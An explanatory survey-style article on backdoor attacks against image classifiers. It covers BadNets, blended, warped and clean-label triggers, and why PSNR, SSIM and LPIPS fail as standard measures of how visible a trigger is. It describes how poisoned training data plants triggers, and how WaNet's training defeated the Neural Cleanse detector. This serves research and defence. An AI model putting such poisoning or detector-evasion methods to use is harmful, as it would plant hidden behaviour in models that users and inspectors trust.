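# Why there is no standard metric for the visibility of backdoor triggers

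## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean for one to be visible?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except on inputs that carry a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. For these models, the trigger is a change to the picture, such as a sticker, a faint pattern, a slight warp or a shift in colour. Researchers who design these attacks often claim that people will not notice their trigger. The field has no standard way to check this claim, partly because the word "visible" covers several different properties.

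In the best-known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a small sticker on it. They pasted a picture of a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some training photographs, changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the detector on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The detector misclassified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs when the sticker was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower. On clean signs, the yellow-square detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained only on unaltered pictures, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would have had no reason to suspect it. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it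 note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, "speed limit" is the target class, the answer the attacker wants. A poisoned image is one the attacker has altered and placed in the training data. A triggered image is any image with the trigger applied, whether in training or later. The relabelled copies were both poisoned and triggered, while the photograph taken near the office was only triggered, because nobody trained a model on it.

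The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\,\right]$$

where $x$ is an image with true label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $T$ is the function that applies the trigger, and $f$ is the trained model. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. A model that calls a speed-limit sign a speed-limit sign has not fallen for anything.

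The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers poisoning attacks hard to carry out in the real world because they require control over the training process. It describes real incidents involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, but none involving an image model.

### Patches, patterns and transformations

Image triggers mostly take one of three forms, which differ in how much of the picture they touch and how strongly.

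A local patch makes a large change to a small region of the image. Examples include the stickers in BadNets and the small block of bright pixels that Gu and colleagues put in the corner of handwritten digits. A patch can also be an ordinary object. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition with a pair of glasses that the attacker could wear in front of the camera.

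Other triggers spread a faint pattern over the whole image and change each pixel only a little. In the blending attack, Chen and colleagues mix a second picture into the photograph. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise, and remark that the noise can be blended in more strongly than the cartoon before people notice it. The SIG attack adds sinusoidal stripes across the image, and ReFool makes its pattern look like a reflection.

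A transformation changes the pixels already in the image without bringing in a second picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly and smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled. Another attack applies an Instagram filter, which changes the colours throughout. Nguyen and Tran base their design on the claim that people are very good at spotting a part of an image that does not belong, but poor at recognising small geometric changes. If that holds, a warp can move many pixels and still go unnoticed.

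In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) re-implemented attacks of all these kinds on six image datasets and measured how much of the image each one changed. The BadNets corner square altered 1.5% of the pixels on average, the WaNet warp 73%, the cartoon blend 98% and the Instagram filter 99%. (They class blending as a transformation, not a pattern, so the division between kinds is partly conventional.) These percentages are a poor guide to what a person would notice, since the corner square is a stark black-and-white block and the warp leaves every object in place.

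### What "visible" can mean

Calling a trigger invisible may mean that people cannot tell the triggered image from its original. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "invisibility" for this sense. Calling a trigger invisible may also mean that the triggered image looks like a normal picture, whether or not it differs from the original. They call this "visual benignness". Or it may mean that no inspection, by a person or by software, would reveal the backdoor.

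A triggered image can differ visibly from the original and still look natural on its own. The Instagram filter makes an obvious difference when the two versions are side by side, yet people post filtered pictures every day. Similarly, a face with glasses differs plainly from the same face without them, but nobody finds glasses suspicious. If a person cannot see any difference from the original, however, the triggered image looks exactly as natural as the original did.

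Passing both of these tests does not mean that the backdoor is hard to find, as WaNet shows. When Nguyen and Tran used ordinary training on warped images, their models learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a program that looks for backdoors by reconstructing candidate triggers from the model, readily exposed them. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with other, randomly disturbed warps and kept the correct labels on them, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor. Neural Cleanse no longer caught the models, although the trigger looked the same to a person as before.

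Visibility is how readily a person notices the trigger under stated viewing conditions, whereas stealthiness is the broader property of being hard to detect by any inspection, human or automatic. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that nobody can observe stealthiness directly, because no finite set of checks covers every possible inspection. Researchers can instead measure traces, or footprints, in the image, in the model's internal features and in its parameters. Many attack papers use "stealthy" and "invisible" interchangeably.

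### Who looks, and when

The definition of visibility includes "under stated viewing conditions" because whether people notice a trigger depends partly on what they can compare the image with. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inspector on this basis. An informed inspector has the original of the suspect image. A knowledgeable inspector lacks the original but has other clean images from the same dataset, and so knows what its images usually look like. A referenceless inspector has neither, like a novice who downloads a finished model from the internet. In the user study that Liu and colleagues based on these categories, people flagged the Instagram filter in 98.6% of cases when they could see the original beside it, but in only 33% to 39% without it.

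An inspector may not have the original image to compare against. If an attacker tampered with pictures in an existing dataset, its owner may have kept a clean copy. Chen and colleagues, however, imagine an insider who adds around 50 new images to a collection of some 600,000 without access to the rest, so the owner never had clean versions of the poisoned images. If the trigger is a Post-it note on a real stop sign, no clean version of the photograph exists. Without an original, an inspector can only judge whether the picture looks normal.

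Visibility also depends on when people look. They may examine the training data, before or during training, or the inputs the model receives in use, and attackers do not have to show the same trigger at both points. Chen and colleagues prefer a weak blend for poisoned images, which somebody might examine, and a strong one at test time, because stronger patterns make the attack succeed more often. For the glasses trigger, they use an overlay at a fifth of full strength in the training pictures and glasses at full strength in use. Turner and colleagues also train with a faint corner pattern and consider an attacker who later applies it at full contrast, because in some settings nothing limits how visible the trigger can be by then. In one attack that Liu and colleagues tested, the trigger stays hidden until test time.

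A claim that a trigger is hard to see is incomplete unless its author says whether it refers to the training images or the images the model receives during use. Tajalli and colleagues found that several recent attacks make smaller changes to the training images than to the later ones, so any measurement of the trigger depends on which set the evaluator picks. WaNet is simpler in this respect because its attacker applies the same fixed warp at both stages. But Nguyen and Tran also assume that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over, as Gu and colleagues do in the stop-sign case. The victim then never receives the poisoned training images and can see the trigger only in images that arrive during use.

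Someone who inspects the training data can notice wrong labels as well as the trigger. In the original form of the attack, a poisoned image keeps its old content but gets the target class as its label. If the target is "bird", the dataset contains pictures of other things labeled "bird". A person who looked at the image and label together would see that something was wrong even if the trigger were invisible.

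Turner and colleagues tested how easily such images can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which came from the attacker, by loss, which is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 highest-ranked images were the attacker's, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random draw of 300, and a person could see at once that their labels were wrong. Most of the poisoned images ranked lower, but an inspector who finds 20 bad labels of the same kind has good reason to keep looking. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), treats wrong labels as conspicuous evidence that simple consistency checks can expose. Clean-label poisoning removes this evidence because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class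 and keeps their true labels, often adding a distortion that makes the image hard to classify without the trigger. Comparing pixels cannot detect a wrong label, since the label is not part of the image.

### An agreed measure and a missing one

Researchers can compare whether backdoors work across papers because the basic measurement is the same everywhere. They apply the trigger and count how many images the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The details vary a little; Chen and colleagues, for instance, count a triggered image as a success only if the model gives the target class a probability above 0.85. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) include attack success rate among the regular metrics in *BackdoorBench*, a software benchmark that covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, without needing to argue for it.

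The same benchmark uses seven different image-quality scores to measure how hard the triggers are to see. Two years later, Tajalli and colleagues still describe stealthiness as "inconsistently defined and measured". Researchers even disagree about whether particular triggers are visible. Wu and colleagues list the blending attack, SIG and ReFool as having invisible triggers, but Nguyen and Tran write that humans can easily spot all three. Both may be right for different pattern strengths, observers or pictures, and there is no agreed measurement that would settle the question.

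## What were PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS designed to measure?

Attack papers often support a claim of invisibility with one of three scores, PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, all of which were developed for purposes other than studying backdoors. PSNR and SSIM come from work on compressing and transmitting images, where engineers want to know how much an image has degraded by the time it reaches the viewer. LPIPS comes from research on neural networks that generate or repair images.

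PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference metrics, which means they need the original image as well as the altered one, whereas a no-reference metric needs only the altered image. A full-reference score is therefore relevant to an inspector who has the original. It does not measure whether a picture would look normal to someone who has nothing to compare it with.

### PSNR and the size of an error

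Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) extends the signal-to-noise ratio, an old engineering measurement of how strong a signal is relative to its noise, as the US Institute for Telecommunication Sciences notes in *Peak Signal-to-Noise Ratio (PSNR) Standards*. It is a rescaled form of the mean squared error (MSE). Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, define the two as

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}(x,y)=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)}$$

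where $x$ is the original image, $y$ is the altered one, $N$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in each image, and $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. To compute PSNR, one subtracts the images pixel by pixel, squares the differences, averages the squares and converts the result to decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller error.

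If every pixel is off by one grey level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 48.1 dB. If every pixel is off by ten levels, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR falls to 28.1 dB. The PSNR is also 28.1 dB if one pixel in a hundred is off by 100 levels and the others are unchanged, because the MSE is still 100. For identical images, the MSE is zero and the PSNR is infinite.

Wang and Bovik give several reasons why squared error dominated signal processing for more than fifty years. It takes little computation, has no settings to choose and is easy to optimise. It also has a physical meaning, the energy of the error. If a picture passes through several independent sources of noise, their MSEs add up, so an engineer can work out how much each stage contributed. And because everybody else reports it, a new result is easy to compare with old ones. Gauss, who introduced the measure into statistics, remarked that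 it was arbitrary in relation to the actual losses in an application.

Nothing in the formula represents human vision. The MSE stays the same if the pixels of both images are shuffled in the same way. It also doesn't depend on which image the error is added to, whether a pixel becomes lighter or darker, or whether the pixel belongs to a face or a patch of gravel. Using MSE to predict what people see means assuming that these things don't matter to people either, and Wang and Bovik argue that none of these assumptions is even roughly true.

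The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes a standard for computing PSNR on video, titled *Reference algorithm for computing peak signal to noise ratio*. The algorithm corrects for constant shifts in position, time and brightness before it measures the error. The ITU describes the result as a useful benchmark for judging improvements in new perceptual metrics.

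### SSIM and the structure of a picture

Most early attempts to improve on MSE kept the error signal but gave more weight to the parts people would notice. *Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) moved away from this approach by introducing the structural similarity index (SSIM).

One reason Wang and colleagues moved away from the older models was that a visible change need not be a bad one. If every pixel of a photograph becomes brighter by the same factor, people can easily see the difference, but few would object to it. They also doubted the experiments behind those models, which had measured the threshold at which a simple pattern becomes just visible. Most image processing deals with distortions well above that threshold, and few studies had shown that the results carried over. This is a problem for anyone who wants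 to measure a hidden trigger, because the trigger is supposed to lie near or below the threshold, the range that Wang and colleagues chose not to base their metric on.

They assumed instead that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, and set out to measure how much of it survives. In the usual version, a program slides a window of 11 × 11 pixels over both images, normally in greyscale. Pixels near the centre of the window count for more than those at its edge (the weights follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels and add up to 1). At each position the program computes three terms. Two of them compare a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$ with the same formula, which gives 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 if they differ:

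$$r(a,b,C)=\frac{C+2ab}{C+a^2+b^2}$$

Here $C$ is a small constant. The three terms are

$$l=r(\mu_x,\mu_y,C_1)\qquad c=r(\sigma_x,\sigma_y,C_2)\qquad s=\frac{C_3+\sigma_{xy}}{C_3+\sigma_x\sigma_y}$$

The luminance term $l$ compares the average brightness inside the window, $\mu_x$ in the original and $\mu_y$ in the altered image. The contrast term $c$ compares the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, which measure how much the pixels vary around those averages. The structure term $s$ uses the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ and is close to an ordinary correlation coefficient: it is high if the two windows have their light and dark areas in the same places. The constants keep the fractions stable when a denominator comes close to zero. The usual choice is $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$, with $L$ again the range of pixel values. Multiplying the three terms then gives

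$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=l\,c\,s=l\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Finally, the program averages this value over all window positions. The average is 1 only if the images are identical, and it can fall below zero if one image reverses the light and dark areas of the other.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a boat and five altered copies, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM is 0.990 for a copy that is uniformly brighter or darker, 0.917 for one with stretched contrast, 0.775 for one with scattered black and white specks, 0.705 for a blurred one and 0.695 for one with heavy JPEG compression. These scores match how good the copies look much better than the nearly constant MSE does. But SSIM is meant to give a high score to some changes that are easy to see. Wang and colleagues say that the contrast-stretched copy is visibly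 different from the original but deserves a high score, because a simple adjustment would recover nearly all of the original.

They did claim some links to perception. The luminance term is roughly consistent with Weber's law, according to which people notice relative changes in brightness, not absolute ones. With the usual constants, raising the average brightness of a window from 100 to 110 gives $l=0.995$, and raising it from 10 to 20 gives $l=0.80$. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) disputes the argument, since Weber's law concerns a stimulus against its own background and SSIM compares two separate images. The same critique observes that squared error and SSIM have a good deal in common. Inside a window,

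$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

so both scores combine the same five statistics, in different ways.

Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* that the streaming and social media industries use SSIM to control the compression of billions of pictures and videos a year. They also call SSIM a "bendable ruler". Popular software packages differ in the shape of the window, how they treat the borders of the image and whether they shrink large images first, so the same pair of pictures can get different scores.

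### How researchers test a quality metric

A quality metric is meant to replace human judges, so researchers test it against human ratings. They take a set of high-quality images, make distorted versions, and ask people to rate each one. The average rating of an image is its mean opinion score. The researchers then compute the metric for the same images and check how well the results agree with the mean opinion scores.

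To test SSIM, Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs to various degrees, producing 175 JPEG images and 169 in the newer JPEG2000 format. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a continuous scale marked "Bad", "Poor", "Fair", "Good" and "Excellent". The researchers adjusted for the habits of individual raters, averaged the ratings, and fitted a curve that converts each metric's values into predicted ratings. They compared the predicted and actual ratings using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric ranks the images in the same order as the raters. SSIM did better than PSNR and two other metrics on every measure.

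The procedure came from the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), which had collected more than 26,000 ratings of video clips from eight laboratories. Wang and colleagues report that most of the sophisticated models in that earlier test were statistically no better than PSNR.

Much of the later work relies on a few public datasets. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, the paper that introduced LPIPS, give the approximate sizes of three of them:

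| Dataset | Original images | Kinds of distortion | Distorted images | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 29 | 5 | 800 | 25,000 |
| CSIQ | 30 | 6 | 800 | 25,000 |
| TID2013 | 25 | 24 | 3,000 | 500,000 |

The five distortions in LIVE are JPEG compression (which breaks a picture into visible blocks), JPEG2000 compression, blur, white noise, and the damage caused when bits of a JPEG2000 file are lost or flipped in transmission. CSIQ also covers compression, blur and noise. TID2013 has many more varieties of noise and compression, as well as shifts in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. One of its distortions changes separate blocks of the image, which is probably the closest any of the three datasets comes to a patch trigger. A fourth dataset, PIPAL, adds the artefacts left by image restoration algorithms, such as those that sharpen images or remove noise.

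Engineers chose these distortions because their own systems produce them, and most are easy to see. *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) objects to using the datasets for changes that an attacker wants to hide. The paper studies adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations that make an already trained model misclassify an image. A metric can agree closely with the ratings in LIVE because it ranks slightly blurred pictures above badly blurred ones, but this doesn't show that it can rank two pictures whose alterations are both hard to find.

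The rating scale adds to the difficulty. The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), also known as BT.500, sets out how to run such tests for television. One of its scales asks how badly a picture is impaired, in five grades:

- 5: imperceptible
- 4: perceptible, but not annoying
- 3: slightly annoying
- 2: annoying
- 1: very annoying

Four of the five grades are for impairments that the viewer can see, and everything else is a 5. People might find one trigger if they looked for a few seconds longer, but be unable to find another even with a magnifying glass. If all twenty viewers in a test notice neither, both images get a mean opinion score of 5.0, the same as an unaltered copy. The ratings therefore can't be used to check whether a metric puts the two triggers in the right order. At the other end, the scale separates an annoying impairment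 from a very annoying one, although either would expose the attacker. Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue that metrics built on such ratings are not sensitive enough to imperceptible changes, and they propose a finer scale.

The scale makes sense for television, since a broadcaster has no reason to spend money on reducing damage that no viewer can see. BT.500 also specifies the room's lighting, the display's brightness and the viewer's distance, which for a picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels is about 3.2 times the picture's height. At that distance, neighbouring pixels are one sixtieth of a degree apart at the eye. The formulas for PSNR and SSIM have no term for viewing distance, so a picture gets the same score whether someone views it across a room or enlarges it on a screen.

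### LPIPS and the features of a neural network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) grew out of the "perceptual loss" used in image generation. Researchers training networks to synthesise or sharpen images had good results when they compared the internal responses of VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, to the output and the target image, instead of comparing the two images pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how well this comparison matched human perception, and whether human judgements could improve it.

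To compute LPIPS, one feeds both images into such a network and records the responses at several of its layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one for every pattern (or "channel") that the layer responds to. The distance between an original $x$ and an altered image $x_0$ is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

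where $l$ now stands for a layer, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of its grid. The list of responses at row $h$ and column $w$ is $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ for the original and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}$ for the altered image, each rescaled to length 1. The vector $w_l$ has one weight per channel, and $\odot$ means that each difference is multiplied by its own weight. One then squares the weighted differences, adds them up, averages over the grid and sums over the layers. Identical images have a distance of 0, so a lower LPIPS means greater similarity, the reverse of PSNR and SSIM.

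The weights come from people. Zhang and colleagues cut patches of 64 × 64 pixels out of photographs and distorted each patch in two ways. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which version was closer to the original. An answer took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour shifts, spatial warps and artefacts from neural networks, 425 kinds in all counting combinations. In the simplest version of LPIPS, the network itself stays fixed and only the weights change, to minimise

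$$\mathcal{L}=-h\log G(d_0,d_1)-(1-h)\log\left(1-G(d_0,d_1)\right)$$

where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the distances of the two distorted patches from the original, $h$ records which of them the person chose (0 or 1), and $G$ is a small additional network that turns the two distances into a predicted probability of that choice. The loss is small if the predictions match the choices. The VGG version has 1,472 weights, none of them negative. Zhang and colleagues also fitted weights for two other classifiers, AlexNet and SqueezeNet. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) uses the VGG version and describes it as a generalisation of the perceptual loss. Since the versions give different values, an LPIPS figure means little without the name of the network.

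On six test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people's choices 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for plain pixel distance, which ranks altered copies of an image exactly as PSNR does. Guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so LPIPS's lead is larger than it looks. Two of the test sets contained the same kinds of distortion as LPIPS's training data, which favours LPIPS. On the other four, made from the output of real image-processing algorithms, LPIPS agreed with people 65.3% of the time and SSIM 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions such as warps.

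Asking people which of two distorted patches is closer to the original shows which change is larger, but both changes may be obvious. Zhang and colleagues also worried that people could decide for themselves what "closer" meant, so they ran a second experiment, on just noticeable differences, which comes much nearer to measuring visibility. Participants saw an original patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, a second patch for one second, then said whether the two were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 distorted patches.

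Participants took 27.9% of the distorted patches for identical copies, so the experiment included many changes near the limit of what people notice. Each participant also saw 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise on one side. Participants answered "same" for 70.4% of the controls, so they reported a difference in at least 12% of the identical pairs, and in more if anyone missed the heavy noise.

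Zhang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the distance each metric gave them. With a good metric, the pairs that people confuse should come first. Metrics that had predicted the two-way choices well tended to do well here too. Across networks similar to AlexNet, the correlation between performance on the two tasks was 0.928. This is evidence that LPIPS captures something about barely visible changes, although its weights came from the two-way choices. But 0.928 is not the correlation between LPIPS and the share of people who notice a change, and the experiment does not establish an LPIPS value below which a change is invisible.

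The image patches used to collect human judgments for LPIPS were small so that people would respond to low-level detail and not to what the picture showed. But people have to recognise a stop sign to judge whether a sticker on it looks suspicious.

### Other scores in backdoor papers

Backdoor papers also report several other scores, some of which do not compare an image with its original:

- An $L_p$ norm, $\left(\sum_i|x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, measures the overall size of the pixel changes and gives more weight to the largest ones as $p$ increases, until $L_\infty$ is simply the largest single change.
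- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a neural network's features across two collections of images, which, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues note, makes it imprecise for judging a single picture.
- BRISQUE is a no-reference metric that measures how far the local brightness patterns of an image depart from those of natural photographs, an approach that Venkataramanan and colleagues trace through several related metrics.
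- CLIP-based quality scores use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate whether an image fits a phrase such as "a good photo" better than its opposite.

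## What do backdoor papers report, and can their figures be compared?

Two years after BadNets, Li, Xue and colleagues argued in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) that a system administrator could easily spot the triggers then in use. They proposed defining invisibility to people with two scores, LPIPS and the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS), which is related to SSIM and comes from research on adversarial perturbations.

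One of Li and colleagues' attacks hides the trigger by steganography, which means concealing a message in an ordinary file. In a colour image, each pixel has three eight-digit binary values. The attacker overwrites the last digit of a value with a piece of the trigger, which changes the value by at most one level. Li and colleagues allow up to four digits, because beyond that a value can change by more than 15 levels, which they consider a dramatic difference. When a random message fills the whole image, the PSNR is about 51 dB with one digit per value and about 32 dB at their limit of four.

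The later BackdoorBench uses a different set of scores from PASS and LPIPS, and three attack papers from 2026 each use yet another set. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues) attacks all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection at once, with a separate noise pattern for each class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues) looks for other patterns that still activate a backdoor after a defender has neutralised the original trigger. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues) trains a network to make a new trigger for every image. It attacks models that learn from unlabelled pictures and that other people then build classifiers on.

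| Work | Scores | Image sizes (pixels) | Value that counts as invisible | Asked people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SSIM, FID, BRISQUE, four CLIP-based scores | 32 × 32, 64 × 64 | none | no |
| Lin and colleagues | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | 224 × 224 | PSNR of 26 to 34 dB | no |
| Abad and colleagues | SSIM, LPIPS | 32 × 32, 64 × 64 | LPIPS up to 0.5 | no |
| Wang, Hasan and colleagues | SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS, FSIM, FID | 32 × 32, 224 × 224 | none | no |

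SSIM is the only score that all four works report. FSIM, the feature similarity index, is a full-reference metric that compares edges and other fine features of the two images.

### BackdoorBench's verdict on stealthiness

BackdoorBench makes the widest comparison, using four CLIP-based scores for quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. Triggered and clean images differ little on these scores in most cases, so Wu and colleagues conclude that most attacks are stealthy. They do not say how large the difference must be before an attack no longer counts as stealthy.

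They discuss two exceptions. The LF attack restricts its trigger to low frequencies, which are broad, gradual variations across the image, but it doesn't limit how much the altered image differs from the original, and it scores poorly on FID. The Input-Aware attack uses a network to generate its trigger, also without such a limit, and the trigger is often easy to see.

The verdict seems inconsistent with the same paper's classification of triggers. Wu and colleagues class eight of their 20 attacks as visible, including the BadNets patch, and LF as invisible. Yet LF is one of the two attacks that stand out in their scores, and they class several attacks as visible without discussing them as exceptions.

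Wu and colleagues calculate FID between the triggered images and clean images of the target class, so it partly reflects the mismatch between picture and label. If an attacker adds an invisible trigger to pictures of dogs, trucks and ships and relabels them all as birds, the FID will be high because those pictures do not look like birds. A clean-label attacker, who alters only pictures of birds, starts with a much lower FID even if the trigger is obvious. The mismatch may interest someone who inspects a dataset, but it is separate from the visibility of the trigger. Wang, Hasan and colleagues describe their FID as a comparison between triggered images and clean images in general, so the two papers use the same name for different measurements.

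### When the choice of score decides the result

In *IU*, the ranking of two attacks depends on which score one reads. Lin and colleagues compare their triggers with those of an earlier attack on all classes, Univ, which blends a visible pattern into the picture. They train their trigger generator with a penalty of

$$\max\left(0,\;p-\mathrm{PSNR}\right)$$

which is zero once the triggered image reaches a PSNR of $p$ decibels. A second penalty pushes the generator to make the attack succeed. They ran the training with five values of $p$:

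| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.30 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, $p=26$ | 26.42 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, $p=28$ | 28.70 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, $p=30$ | 30.00 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, $p=32$ | 32.36 | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, $p=34$ | 34.10 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

At $p=26$, the IU trigger has about a fifth of Univ's squared error, yet it is worse than Univ on both SSIM and LPIPS. The same is true at $p=28$. A paper that reported only PSNR could have claimed a clear win for IU at every setting. Lin and colleagues report all three scores and acknowledge the reversal. They use $p=30$ for their main experiments. Of the five values, it is the lowest at which IU beats Univ on all three scores. Higher values reduce attack success, which in one set of runs fell from 91.3% at $p=30$ to 82.0% at $p=34$.

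Wang, Hasan and colleagues score eight attacks on five metrics. Turning their figures into ranks, with 1 for the attack that the metric rates as closest to clean images, gives:

| Attack | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | FSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSBA | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IMPERATIVE | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| CTRL | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| SSLBKD | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| BadEncoder | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
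| WaNet | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Instagram filter "Xpro2" | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Instagram filter "Kelvin" | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The metrics rank the attacks at the top of the table fairly consistently, but not the rest. SSLBKD is third on FSIM and last on FID. The Xpro2 filter is third on FID and second from last on SSIM. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between SSIM and PSNR is 0.62, but without DSBA and IMPERATIVE it drops to 0.09, almost no correlation. Six attacks are too few to establish much about the metrics in general, but they show that an author with a middling attack could often find a metric that makes it look good.

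DSBA comes second to CTRL on LPIPS, with 0.00421 against 0.00057. Wang, Hasan and colleagues call CTRL's advantage marginal and describe SSIM and PSNR as critical metrics, but DSBA's LPIPS is about seven times as high. Both values are tiny, though, and perhaps nobody could see either trigger. If so, the ranking doesn't reflect a difference an observer could see, and the same would be true of DSBA's narrow lead over IMPERATIVE on PSNR (36.8 dB against 35.7 dB).

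### Scores as training targets

Another explanation for DSBA's high scores is that its training targets the same or similar measures to those used to evaluate it. The training procedure directly rewards a high SSIM. It also penalises the total squared change, which determines PSNR, and differences in the features of a VGG network, which is close to what LPIPS measures. During training, the procedure adjusts the weights of these penalties in response to all five scores used in the final comparison.

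Wang, Hasan and colleagues removed the penalties one group at a time, and the scores depended closely on which group was missing. Without the penalty on SSIM and total change, SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.292, its lowest value in any of the runs. Without the VGG penalty, LPIPS rose from 0.004 to 0.083, its worst value. PSNR was lowest, at 20.1 dB, when they removed the group that caps the largest pixel change and keeps the trigger smooth. The attack success rate stayed above 99.5% in all three cases. The trigger made without the SSIM penalty is more visible than the one made without the VGG penalty when measured by SSIM, but less visible when measured by LPIPS.

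A trigger trained to score well on SSIM will usually get a high SSIM. That score shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that people cannot see the trigger, because the training may have found changes that people notice and SSIM does not detect. IU's PSNR figures have the same problem. Its SSIM and LPIPS figures are more informative because the training did not use those metrics, and IU scored worse than Univ on both at the lower settings.

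### Where the cut-offs come from

The papers that offer a decibel threshold for invisibility have not derived it from observers. Lin and colleagues chose the range of 26 to 34 dB because most earlier attacks that call themselves invisible fall within it, which makes the argument circular unless somebody showed that the earlier triggers were invisible. Their main setting of 30 dB also allows a larger error than the four-digit limit of Li and colleagues, which is about 32 dB. Lin and colleagues print enlarged versions of their example pictures because a trigger might go unnoticed in a small figure. They state that the triggers remain imperceptible in the enlargements, but this is their own judgement.

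Abad and colleagues report that their alternative triggers have LPIPS values below 0.29, "well within the imperceptibility threshold". The highest value they measured was 0.287, and their threshold is 0.5, above which, they write, people generally perceive a change. They cite a 2023 paper by Ghazanfari and colleagues on R-LPIPS, a version of the metric meant to withstand adversarial manipulation. Zhang and colleagues established no such threshold for the original LPIPS, and one that suits R-LPIPS may not suit the original.

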